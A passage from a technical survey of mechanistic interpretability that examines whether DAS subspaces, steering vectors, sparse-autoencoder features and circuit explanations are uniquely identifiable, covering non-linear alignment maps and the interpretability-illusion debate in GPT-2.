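Runs can also differ because one of them has not finished training. On a sentiment task in the small model Pythia-160m, the three cross-entropy runs had 1.47, 1.38 and 0.15 times the effect of whole-state patching after one pass. After ten passes, their average was 2.10 times, the largest effect Tanyel and Ayvaz found for any single direction on this task. The third run had scored low because it was slow to train, not because it had found a second solution.

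Similar scores also don't establish that repeated searches found the same direction. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated an earlier study's search for a sentiment direction in Pythia-410m, the three runs scored between 198.5% and 199.0% of the effect of whole-state patching. Runs that found the same direction would have scores this close, but two orthogonal directions in the three-unit network also have exactly equal scores.

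### Higher ranks and earlier layers

Above rank one, equal scores are even weaker evidence that two searches found the same subspace. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained subspaces of up to 64 dimensions at the same site. On tasks with two possible answers, the rank-64 subspaces contained 91% to 99% of the top eigenvector (median per model), and their other dimensions added no effect, as the first-order theory predicts. If those 63 dimensions stayed near their random starting values in a 768-dimensional model, two runs could produce subspaces that have the same effect but share little beyond one well-determined direction. The average squared cosine of their principal angles would be about 0.10 (calculated, not measured), where 1 means that the subspaces are identical.

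For layers inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effects of the subspaces found in repeated runs, but not the angles between those subspaces. The agreement at the last state may not hold in earlier layers, because the first-order theory is much less accurate there.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from such a layer in *Beyond the Readout*. They studied how Gemma4-12B, which accepts text and images, solves problems such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, presented either as text or as a picture of the text. For each of the four combinations of format and operation, they trained DAS three times with rank 22 on layer 43 of 48, where the state has 3,840 dimensions. A swap counted as a success only if the model then wrote the whole answer to the source problem. Average success rates ranged from 69% for subtraction in images to 86% for subtraction in text.

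Overlap here is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces. The subspaces for addition and subtraction overlapped by 0.45, and those from repeated runs on the same operation overlapped more. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.006, so the searches return to a common region. But part of the agreement may come from the starting point, because every run began inside the span of the directions that account for 90% of the variation in the states.

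Quite different subspaces can have much of the same effect. At an overlap of 0.45, if all 22 principal angles were equal, each would be 48 degrees. Yet a subspace trained on one operation and used on the other, in the same format, kept 77% of its effect on average, where 0% is the success of a random subspace and 100% is that of a subspace trained on the second operation itself.

The results by seed contain a more direct test. Two of the three subspaces for addition in text have success rates on text within about 1% of each other. When Juan and colleagues used them on pictures of additions, one recovered 35% of the effect and the other 25%. If this difference is real, the two runs found subspaces that are equivalent on the inputs used in training but not on new ones, much like the two readings of the three-unit network. But the standard test uses only 128 pairs, so the gap amounts to about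 nine answers, and chance could explain some of it. The three subspaces for subtraction in images showed no such spread when used on text, where each recovered 69% or 70% of the effect.

How much repeated runs can differ depends partly on whether the network needs every dimension of the subspace. Juan and colleagues split the 22 dimensions in Gemma into two halves. The half most closely aligned with periodic patterns in the numbers, such as those that repeat every ten, recovered 23% of the full effect, and the other half recovered 7%. Recovering the full effect took both halves. In Llama 3.1-8B, 11 of 16 dimensions recovered 84% of the effect and the other five did little on their own, so repeated runs can differ more there.

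### Steering vectors

Steering vectors also vary, but how much depends on whether a formula or a search produces them. The usual formula takes the average difference between the model's states for two contrasting sets of inputs. It gives a single answer for any dataset, so only the choice of data can change it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests this on 36 datasets by comparing vectors from random subsets with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The smaller samples appear to come from the same 500 pairs, which raises the similarity somewhat. A stable average also doesn't show that other vectors would fail to steer the model.

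Vectors found by gradient descent vary much more. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trains vectors to make a model treat a meaningless codename as a known concept, such as "City 12345" as London or "abcdef" as division by four. For one codenamed function, five training runs with different seeds gave vectors with "appreciably low" cosine similarities to one another. These vectors also had very low cosine similarities to the average difference between the model's states for the real concept and for the codename.

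We expect learned steering vectors to vary more between runs than rank-one DAS directions, because a component that doesn't affect later layers changes the effect of a swap but not of steering. If a steering vector starts with such a component, the loss provides no gradient to remove it, so runs with different initializations keep different components.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether such differences matter for a model's behaviour. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v by averaging the difference between the middle-layer states over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. A classifier scored how strongly the trait appeared in the steered model's text. They compared two vectors using Cohen's d (the difference between the average scores divided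 by the standard deviation) and treated values between −0.2 and 0.2 as negligible.

In one experiment, they added to v a random unit vector orthogonal to it and compared the results on 100 prompts. With ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. In another, they replaced v with the first principal component of the states, the direction along which the states vary most. Its cosine with v ranged from −0.54 to +0.32 across the ten combinations of trait and model, but d stayed below 0.27. Two of the ten values, 0.23 and 0.25, exceeded the threshold they had set. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19, and they describe the two vectors as nearly opposite but equivalent in effect.

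### Is the added vector large enough to matter?

The random vector has length one, while v's length depends on the averaging. Adding the random vector turns v by 45 degrees if v also has length one, but by only 6 degrees if v has length ten. Raising the steering strength, as Venkatesh and Kurapath did up to a factor of three, doesn't change this angle, because the factor multiplies both v and the random vector.

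Even a turn of 45 degrees is a mild test if the added vector is random, because nearly any network would pass it. Llama's states have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector of length one typically has a component of only 1/64 along any given direction. If the formality score depends on a single direction, the random vector changes the score by about 1.6% as much as a vector of the same length along that direction.

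The experiment supports the modest claim that a trait score leaves the steering vector largely undetermined, as we would expect when a single number constrains thousands of coordinates. It gives much less support to the claim that the added vectors leave the model's whole output unchanged, because Venkatesh and Kurapath chose them to be orthogonal to v, and a vector orthogonal to v may still affect later layers.

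### Does a small d establish equivalence?

With 100 independent texts for each vector, d has a standard error of about 0.14. If two vectors had the same effect, the average size of d would be 0.11, close to the 0.12 and 0.13 that Venkatesh and Kurapath observed. Their results are therefore consistent with no difference between the vectors' effects.

But they are also consistent with a difference. To show at the usual 5% level that d lies between −0.2 and 0.2, its 90% confidence interval must fit inside those limits. With 100 independent texts per vector, the interval extends 0.23 to each side of the measured d, so it wouldn't fit even if the measured d were zero. The interval is narrower if the two vectors' scores rise and fall together across prompts, which is plausible because both were used on the same prompts. The correlation would have to exceed 0.26 for the interval to fit with a measured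 d of zero, and 0.82 with a measured d of 0.1.

A further experiment used fifty random vectors for each trait and model. Three of the ten averages exceeded 0.2: 0.24 for politeness in Llama, 0.27 for sentiment in Llama and 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen. These effects are small, as Venkatesh and Kurapath say, but they don't meet the paper's standard of equivalence.

A small d between two vectors also means little unless each vector has a large effect on the trait. If neither changes the trait much, they will look equivalent whatever the angle between them. Comparing each vector with no steering is therefore as important as comparing the vectors with each other.

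### Is the sign of a principal component arbitrary?

The sign of v₂ is arbitrary unless a further rule fixes it, because v₂ and −v₂ describe the same line of greatest variation. A cosine of −0.54 with v could therefore equally well have been +0.54. Ignoring the signs, the ten pairs of axes are between 57 and 85 degrees apart, so they differ a lot, but none are opposites.

The sign does matter when we steer, because −v₂ pushes the state in the opposite direction from v₂. We can use this to check the sentiment result. To first order, reversing a vector reverses its effect, so if v₂ raises sentiment as much as v does, −v₂ must lower it by the same amount, and the scores for v and −v₂ should differ by twice that amount. If −v₂ also looked equivalent to v, neither vector could be having much effect.

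The case that steering vectors are non-identifiable therefore rests mainly on the algebra and on the differences between vectors learned from different seeds. The comparison with principal components is weaker evidence than the cosines make it seem. Some alternative vectors also perform worse than the original. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies steering vectors that reproduce the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning. It describes two vectors trained to be orthogonal to the original, neither of which performed as well.

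### Several directions for refusal

Language models are trained to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced this behaviour to one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) then found several directions that each affect refusal. Intervening on one largely leaves the others intact, which is a stronger form of independence than orthogonality. Each further direction had a weaker effect than the one before.

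Two rotations of the same factors fit equally well and describe the same space, but the refusal directions are not interchangeable, because some have more effect than others. A search that rewards a larger effect could return the strongest direction every time, and a researcher who relied on this agreement would miss the rest.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's state as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few of them for each input. Researchers call these directions features and try to work out what each one means.

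Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This is a loose standard, since it allows the two features to be up to about 46 degrees apart. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

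Unstable features, which recurred in at most 5% of runs, matter less to the model than stable features, which recurred in at least 95%. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of text positions, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them did much less damage to the rebuilt states and to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them. Automatic descriptions also mentioned fragments of words more often for unstable features (39%) than for stable ones (11%).

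Although these features rarely recur one by one, the subspace they span in one run also captures the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different axes within a shared region. In an artificial dataset with known low-dimensional features, their SAEs likewise recovered the right subspace but not the individual features. As in Thurstone's problem, the space is fixed but the axes are not. Like varimax, an SAE favors descriptions with many zeros, but here that is not enough to determine the axes.

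The shared region is large, however. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features fill 59% to 65% of the state's dimensions. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a vector's squared length on average, so agreement between such large subspaces counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds that level. A subspace of a few dimensions that captured the same features would be much better evidence.

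Individual features were less reproducible in larger dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two SAEs with different seeds shared 92% of their features when each had 512, 87% when each had 4,096, and 54% when each had 32,768. The largest SAEs also used twice as many features at a time, so size may not be the only cause. A summary statistic can be stable even when many of the features behind it are not. The share of features with a counterpart in every larger dictionary hardly depended on the seed, and at the largest size it was 48.5% for one seed and 48.8% for the other.

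Some searches reproduce the axes as well. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) tests a method that learns sparse axes for differences in meaning, with five runs in each of seven language models. The similarity between the learned subspaces was 0.81 to 0.89, and the individual axes also agreed substantially. But random starts would have been a harder test, because all runs for a given model began from the same principal components and could differ only through randomness in training.

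### Axes, subspaces and scores

These findings are easy to run together as evidence that "the solution is not unique", but they concern different things:

| What varies | Where | How much |
|---|---|---|
| The axes | SAEs in GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Features recur in 75% of runs on average, while the space spanned by the unstable ones is largely shared |
| The axes, perhaps also the subspace | SAEs of different sizes (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*) | 8% to 46% of features have no match in a second run |
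| The subspace, slightly | Rank-one DAS at the last state (Tanyel and Ayvaz) | 6 to 12 degrees between seeds |
| The subspace, by an uncertain amount | Rank-22 DAS in Gemma (Juan and colleagues) | Overlap above 0.45 between seeds |
| The direction | Learned steering vectors (*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*) | Low cosines between five seeds |
| The direction, with the method | Steering vectors for five traits (Venkatesh and Kurapath) | 57 to 85 degrees, ignoring signs |
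| The direction and its strength | Refusal (Wollschläger and colleagues) | Several independent directions, each weaker than the last |
| Only the score, as far as anyone measured | A slow run of DAS in Pythia-160m (Tanyel and Ayvaz) | 0.15 against about 1.4 times the whole-state effect, until further training |

Variation in the axes is a serious problem for anyone who names individual SAE features. For DAS, only the rows about subspaces matter, and their best evidence comes from rank-one subspaces at the last state, where theory predicts a single answer. Researchers more often use DAS in middle layers and with many dimensions. Nobody seems to have published the angles between the three 256-dimensional subspaces that Geiger and colleagues found in BERT, or between the subspaces found by repeated runs of Boundless DAS in Alpaca.

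## What if the map need not be a rotation, or the algorithm is not fixed?

So far, the search for a subspace could only rotate the network's state, and the researcher chose the algorithm in advance. Both restrictions reduce the number of solutions. If the map can be any invertible function instead of a rotation, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that performs it. Even a network with six hidden neurons has many explanations if the algorithm is not fixed.

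### Arbitrary maps

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the rotation R that DAS uses. Any invertible function φ, called an alignment map, could replace R, with φ⁻¹ applied after the swap to undo φ.

The AND network shows how much an arbitrary map can do. One unusual algorithm for AND computes a single variable, V, which is true if the two inputs differ, and then answers "true" if x₁ is true and V is false. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. If we run the algorithm on base [1, 0] but take V from source [0, 0], V becomes false and the answer changes to "true".

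No rotation can make the network do this. Its output for [1, 0] is −0.52, and swapping along any single direction raises that by at most 0.07, so the answer stays "false". Swapping the whole state produces the output for [0, 0], which is also "false".

A non-linear map can easily give the odd algorithm an interchange accuracy of 100%. We number the inputs [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1] from 1 to 4, and let φ give their states the new coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Each coordinate now identifies the input by itself. Replacing the first coordinate of (3, 3) with that of (1, 1) gives (1, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which state φ⁻¹ assigns to it, and we choose one with a positive output, such as the state in which both neurons are 2. There are 12 mixed pairs like this. The algorithm outputs "true" for three of them and "false" for nine, and we give each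 pair its own state with the required output.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this works in general. Any algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different states. (For transformers, the networks behind language models, they prove that this holds with probability 1 if the weights are random and the arithmetic is exact.)
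- At every layer, some state produces each possible answer, without ties.
- The network is large enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof follows the same steps as the example. The map φ gives every state the network can reach a set of coordinates, each of which is enough to identify that state. This is possible because the reachable states are countable and the real numbers are not. After a swap, the mixed coordinates determine both the base and the source, and therefore the answer the algorithm would give. If one state produces that answer without a tie, so do all states close enough to it. There are uncountably many such states, so each of the countably many mixtures can be assigned its own.

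The resulting map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem doesn't imply that gradient descent could find such a map or that the map would work on new inputs.

### Aligning untrained networks

To test whether such maps can be learned, they used reversible neural networks, which are invertible by design, as alignment maps. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave much lower interchange accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones, as in the original DAS study, but non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The apparent finding that the two comparisons are easier to locate in early layers therefore depended on the choice of map.

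The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on held-out inputs in networks with random weights, which can't do the task at all. But for one algorithm, whose only variable is a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even in trained networks. The non-linear map fit 1,000 training examples for this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but reached at most 55% on the full set of 1,280,000. The map probably had too little capacity for the lookup table that the proof describes.

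Sutter and colleagues then tested four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learn this task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in untrained versions of all four. The largest model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint they tested, including the one before training. Accuracy with rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

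The results on untrained networks go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because almost every test pairs two different inputs, a base and a source, and the map can supply the answer on the resulting mixed states. The network has to produce the answer without the map's help only when the base and source are the same.

In these tests, the same names could appear in the training and test sentences. When the test sentences used only new names, even complex maps failed in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation still did reasonably well. The success with untrained models may therefore have depended on the particular names in the training data.

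### What the restriction to rotations buys

A rotation can't act as a lookup table that treats each pair of inputs separately, as an arbitrary map can. Once we have chosen P, the formula h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b) determines the patched state for every pair. A wrong algorithm can therefore fail, but it may still succeed, since DAS also succeeded in random networks with far more neurons than inputs.

Sutter and colleagues checked this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task compares three pairs of vectors. Write p, q and r for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches". The correct answer is (p and q) or (q and r), which is logically the same as q and (p or r). They trained one network to compute the answer in the first way and another to compute it in the second way, and then searched for both algorithms in each. These are the best interchange accuracies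 in the second layer:

| Variables built into the network | Variables tested | Rotation | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | "p and q", "q and r" | about 100% | about 100% |
| "p and q", "q and r" | q, "p or r" | about 75% | almost as high as for the true variables |
| q, "p or r" | q, "p or r" | about 100% | about 100% |
| q, "p or r" | "p and q", "q and r" | about 65% | about 100% |

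Rotations favour the right algorithm in both networks, while non-linear maps barely distinguish the two algorithms. This is the best evidence for preferring rotations, but the experiment's design helped them, because training forced each network to keep its variables in fixed groups of neurons. Networks trained in the usual way may not separate their variables as neatly.

The usual justification for rotations is the hypothesis that networks encode information in linear subspaces, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues cite apparent exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle or numbers along a helix. A circle still lies in a plane, so swapping the whole plane would transfer the day. But if a variable is the product of two coordinates, no rotation isolates it. Rotations may therefore miss some variables, while richer maps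 find variables that the network doesn't compute, and there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They are inclined to trust rotations in the Pythia experiment, because the accuracy of rotations tracked what the model had learned, but they can't justify this intuition formally. Using a method that assumes how networks encode information to find out how they encode it is also circular.

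Allowing any invertible linear map, not just rotations, already doubles the degrees of freedom at rank k, from k(D − k) to 2k(D − k). When we swap one coordinate under a rotation, we measure the difference between the states along some direction and add it back along the same direction. Under a general invertible linear map, we can measure the difference along v and add it back along a different vector u, provided that v·u = 1. Similarly, oblique rotation in factor analysis has twice as many angles as orthogonal rotation.

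In the earlier two-dimensional case, the input moves the state along (1, 0) and the output depends only on the second coordinate, so the output does not depend on the input. The best rotation still produces an effect of ½. A map that reads along (c, 1) and writes along (0, 1) produces an effect of c, which can be any number. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that DAS, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, finds spurious variables in language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

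### Counting the explanations of XOR

An explanation of a network states which algorithm it runs and where in the network the algorithm's variables are. Two explanations can give the same algorithm and differ only in which subspaces hold its variables. They can also give different algorithms, such as the four for price judgements that Wu and colleagues compared in Alpaca. The algorithm and the locations can vary independently, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without that agreement establishing where each variable is.

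*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts both kinds of alternative in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first chose two algorithms made of logic gates, then searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate variables. They found 159 alignments with 100% interchange accuracy, some for each algorithm.

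Next, they started by finding circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85. For each circuit, they listed the logic gates that its neurons could be computing, given their activations. This gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that use most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

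Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the tasks had to share the same neurons. The number kept falling up to four gates, with no clear change beyond that. Other changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs cut the number of circuits from 52 to 29 on average, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

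Large networks cannot be searched exhaustively, but they too can have alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families, and finds that alternative circuits exist more often when a model is less confident in its answer.

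### How many of these explanations are really different?

Some of the alternatives differ only in their labels. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues find that four of 56 candidate formulas fit, in a total of 12 alignments. One computes "not both inputs are true" and "at least one is true", and answers "true" if both of these hold. Another computes "both are true" and "neither is true", and answers "true" if neither of these holds. The two formulas use the same neurons with "true" and "false" exchanged, so they predict the same result for every possible swap, and the choice between them is as harmless as the choice of sign for a direction.

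The other two formulas are also relabellings of each other, which leaves two algorithms and six alignments. One algorithm computes XOR and then combines the result with "at least one is true", which does not change it. If we discard that algorithm as redundant, only one remains for this network, but its location is still not unique because "at least one is true" could be in either of two neurons.

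The 45,543 circuit interpretations passed a weaker test, without interchange interventions. In one circuit of the same network, two of the 24 interpretations assign the same value to every neuron on every input. They differ in whether one neuron computes "a or b" or copies a, where a is "not both inputs are true" and b is "neither input is true". These gates give different results only if a is false and b is true, which no input can produce. An interchange intervention could produce that combination and might rule out one of the interpretations. The total therefore overstates how many explanations would survive a causal test, though the 159 alignments did survive one.

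Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a general criterion by which two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Formulas that differ only in their labels therefore count as one interpretation.

Nobody can list all the models that implement an algorithm, so the method estimates equivalence from samples. It makes variants of a model by altering components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then tests whether the model's states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of a second model. Two sets of states are similar if a linear transformation turns one into the other with little error. If the two models share an interpretation, the variant should be the closer match only half the time, which gives a score of 1.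 The score falls to 0 if the variant is always the closer match.

They first tried this on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote four algorithms that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. But models in one family also share training data and much of their architecture, so their states could be similar even if their algorithms were not.

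The criterion depends on which alignment maps we allow. If we allow arbitrary maps, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that all algorithms for a task have the same implementations, so they would all be equivalent. Sun and Toneva recognise this, and their measure of similarity is linear. We can use the criterion to merge explanations that differ only in form, but not to decide which maps are legitimate.

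### Can several explanations be true?

One reply to these results is that a system can have several true descriptions, which is clearly true when the descriptions differ in level of detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent. Programs can carry it out in many ways, including the more specific algorithm Adam, so a program that runs Adam is also running stochastic gradient descent. Méloux and colleagues try to exclude such cases by fixing the level of detail and counting two explanations as rivals only if they differ in the algorithm or its location.

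Even at a fixed level of detail, two algorithms can be translations of each other. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss an algorithm with the same structure as hierarchical equality, using the variables B₁ ("the first pair matches") and B₂ ("the second pair matches"). Another algorithm uses D₁ ("the first pair matches") and D₂ ("the final answer is true"). We can calculate either set of variables from the other, because B₂ is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. But changing B₁ alone reverses the answer, while changing D₁ alone doesn't affect it, so we must change both D₁ and D₂ to reproduce a change in B₁. The two descriptions are therefore compatible, as long as each specifies which changes count as changing a single variable.

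If we write true as 1 and false as −1, B₂ is the product of D₁ and D₂, so no linear map, and therefore no rotation, converts one description into the other. Researchers can prefer one description if they allow only linear maps, but they have to accept both if they allow all invertible maps.

Pluralism works best for claims that don't rule out other explanations. Two neurons can both carry a variable, but they can't both be the only place it is found. Méloux and colleagues point out that papers routinely refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one.

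But pluralism can't justify allowing arbitrary maps. If "the network implements this algorithm" means only that some map exists, it is true of every algorithm for the task and carries almost no information. Philosophers faced the same problem decades ago with early accounts of computation, which held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's. Triviality arguments convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers replied by requiring the system's parts, and the causal relations between them, to match those of the computation. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but Sutter and colleagues show that it is still too weak if the map can redefine the parts arbitrarily.

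A more practical reply is that explanations are tools, and several may be equally good for predicting or controlling a model. Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison works well for relabelled formulas, which agree about every swap, but less well for the two readings of the three-unit network, which agree on every tested input and can disagree on new ones. Anyone who relies on one of those readings for new inputs therefore has to choose between them, unlike a physicist using either formulation.

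Simplicity can exclude some of the alternatives. A lookup table for n inputs needs an entry for each of n(n − 1) mixed pairs, or 999,000 entries for 1,000 inputs, while the size of a rotation doesn't depend on the number of inputs. But two rotations of the same rank are equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them. It is also a weak reason to choose between algorithms of similar length. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and report that simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one explanation in their experiments.

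Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach these questions. The maps for the untrained Pythia model did fail when tested on new names. Ordinary held-out data are a weaker test, because non-linear maps still scored above 80% on them in random networks and matched the wrong algorithm in networks trained to use another. Sutter and colleagues ran the stricter test only on the language task, so it is unclear whether maps to the wrong algorithms would also have failed it.

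## Does a subspace that works belong to the network's own mechanism?

Restricting the search to rotations rules out lookup tables, but a direction found this way can still change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues call such directions illusions and argue that DAS can create a variable by activating a path that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Wu and colleagues, who include all five developers of DAS, reply that these directions are genuine facts about the network and that the evidence for calling them illusions is weak.

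### Two inert directions that work together

Suppose a disconnected direction a and a dormant direction b are perpendicular unit vectors. From the base to the source, the state changes by s along a and doesn't change along b. Swapping either direction alone has no effect, because later computation doesn't depend on the value along a, and swapping b leaves the state unchanged.

Now mix them into v = cos α·a + sin α·b. The two states differ by s cos α along v, so the swap adds s cos α·v to the base state. Some of this points along b and has size

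s·cos α·sin α

The difference along a therefore moves the state along b, and b does affect later computation. This shift is largest, at s/2, when the two directions have equal weight (α = 45 degrees). In the three-unit network, a is unit 1, b is unit 2, and their equal mixture is the perfect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

Nobody disputes this algebra. The disagreement is about whether trained models contain such directions, and whether finding one should count as a failure.

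### The name task in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in GPT-2 Small. They used the indirect object identification task, with the same kind of sentence as in the Pythia experiments. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to" with "Mary".

At each position in the text, GPT-2 keeps a state of 768 numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. The MLP computes the activations of 3,072 hidden neurons from the state and multiplies them by a matrix W to get the 768 numbers it adds to the stream.

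Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 chooses the name. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads, but the signal can bypass it through the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from this MLP.

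Makelov and colleagues trained rank-one DAS on activations at the end of the sentence to find a direction that encodes the position of the repeated name. They searched the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP and, separately, the residual stream after layer 8. The test sentences used a new template and new names, objects and places. Base and source differed only in the order of the first two names, for example "Mary and John" in the base and "John and Mary" in the source. A swap that transfers the position should make GPT-2 answer "John" instead of "Mary".

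They measured how much each swap reduces the log odds of the right name over the repeated one. Without a swap, the log odds average 3.3, or about 27 to 1. A 100% reduction brings the average to zero, which favors neither name.

They also split each learned direction into two parts. Since W turns 3,072 numbers into 768, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. The null part of a direction lies in those dimensions, and the effective part is the rest.

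| What the swap replaces | Reduction in log odds | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **MLP in layer 8** | | |
| All hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its effective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null part | 0% | 0.0% |
| **Residual stream after layer 8** | | |
| Whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its effective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
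| Its null part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping activations along the learned direction in the MLP reduces the log odds by almost half, yet replacing all the neurons' activations makes GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the direction's null part, which can do nothing by itself, takes away most of the effect. We would expect both results if the learned direction were a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. In ordinary runs, the null part also separates the two name orders much more clearly than the effective part. The MLP normally adds only a weak position signal to the residual stream, but it adds a strong one after the swap.

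The evidence for an illusion is that the effect depends on the learned direction's null part, not that the null part is large. The null space takes up three-quarters of the MLP's dimensions, so a random direction would typically have a null part of length 0.87, which is longer than the learned direction's, at about 0.65.

In the residual stream, the learned direction works almost as well without its null part. The comparison is a little inexact, though, because every direction in the stream affects some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore took the null part from the directions that three name mover heads do not read, which span 576 of the 768 dimensions. Other components can still read these directions, which may be why the null part has some effect of its own.

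The same contrast appears at rank 100. Swapping the learned MLP subspace reduced the log odds by 62%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its 100 basis vectors into null and effective parts and swapped the 200-dimensional subspace these parts span. This larger subspace contains the original one, but swapping it reduced the log odds by only 17%, because differences along the null directions no longer change the state along the effective ones. In the residual stream, the same expansion raised the effect from 190% to 200%.

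### Does the faithful direction pass the same test?

Wu and colleagues answer that the test would also reject directions that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, Makelov and colleagues treat unit 3 as the faithful direction. But the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so unit 3 has a null part too:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

If we swap with only the effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), when going from x = 1 to x = 5, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. This is only 20% of the original effect, so unit 3 is an illusion by this test.

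The 20% figure depends on leaving the effective part at its original length, which is less than one. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one before they swap. In this network, the rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, one of the perfect directions, so 100% of the effect survives. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but expect it to make the loss even larger. Rescaling also helps in GPT-2, where the 13.5% would be about 8% without it, to first order.

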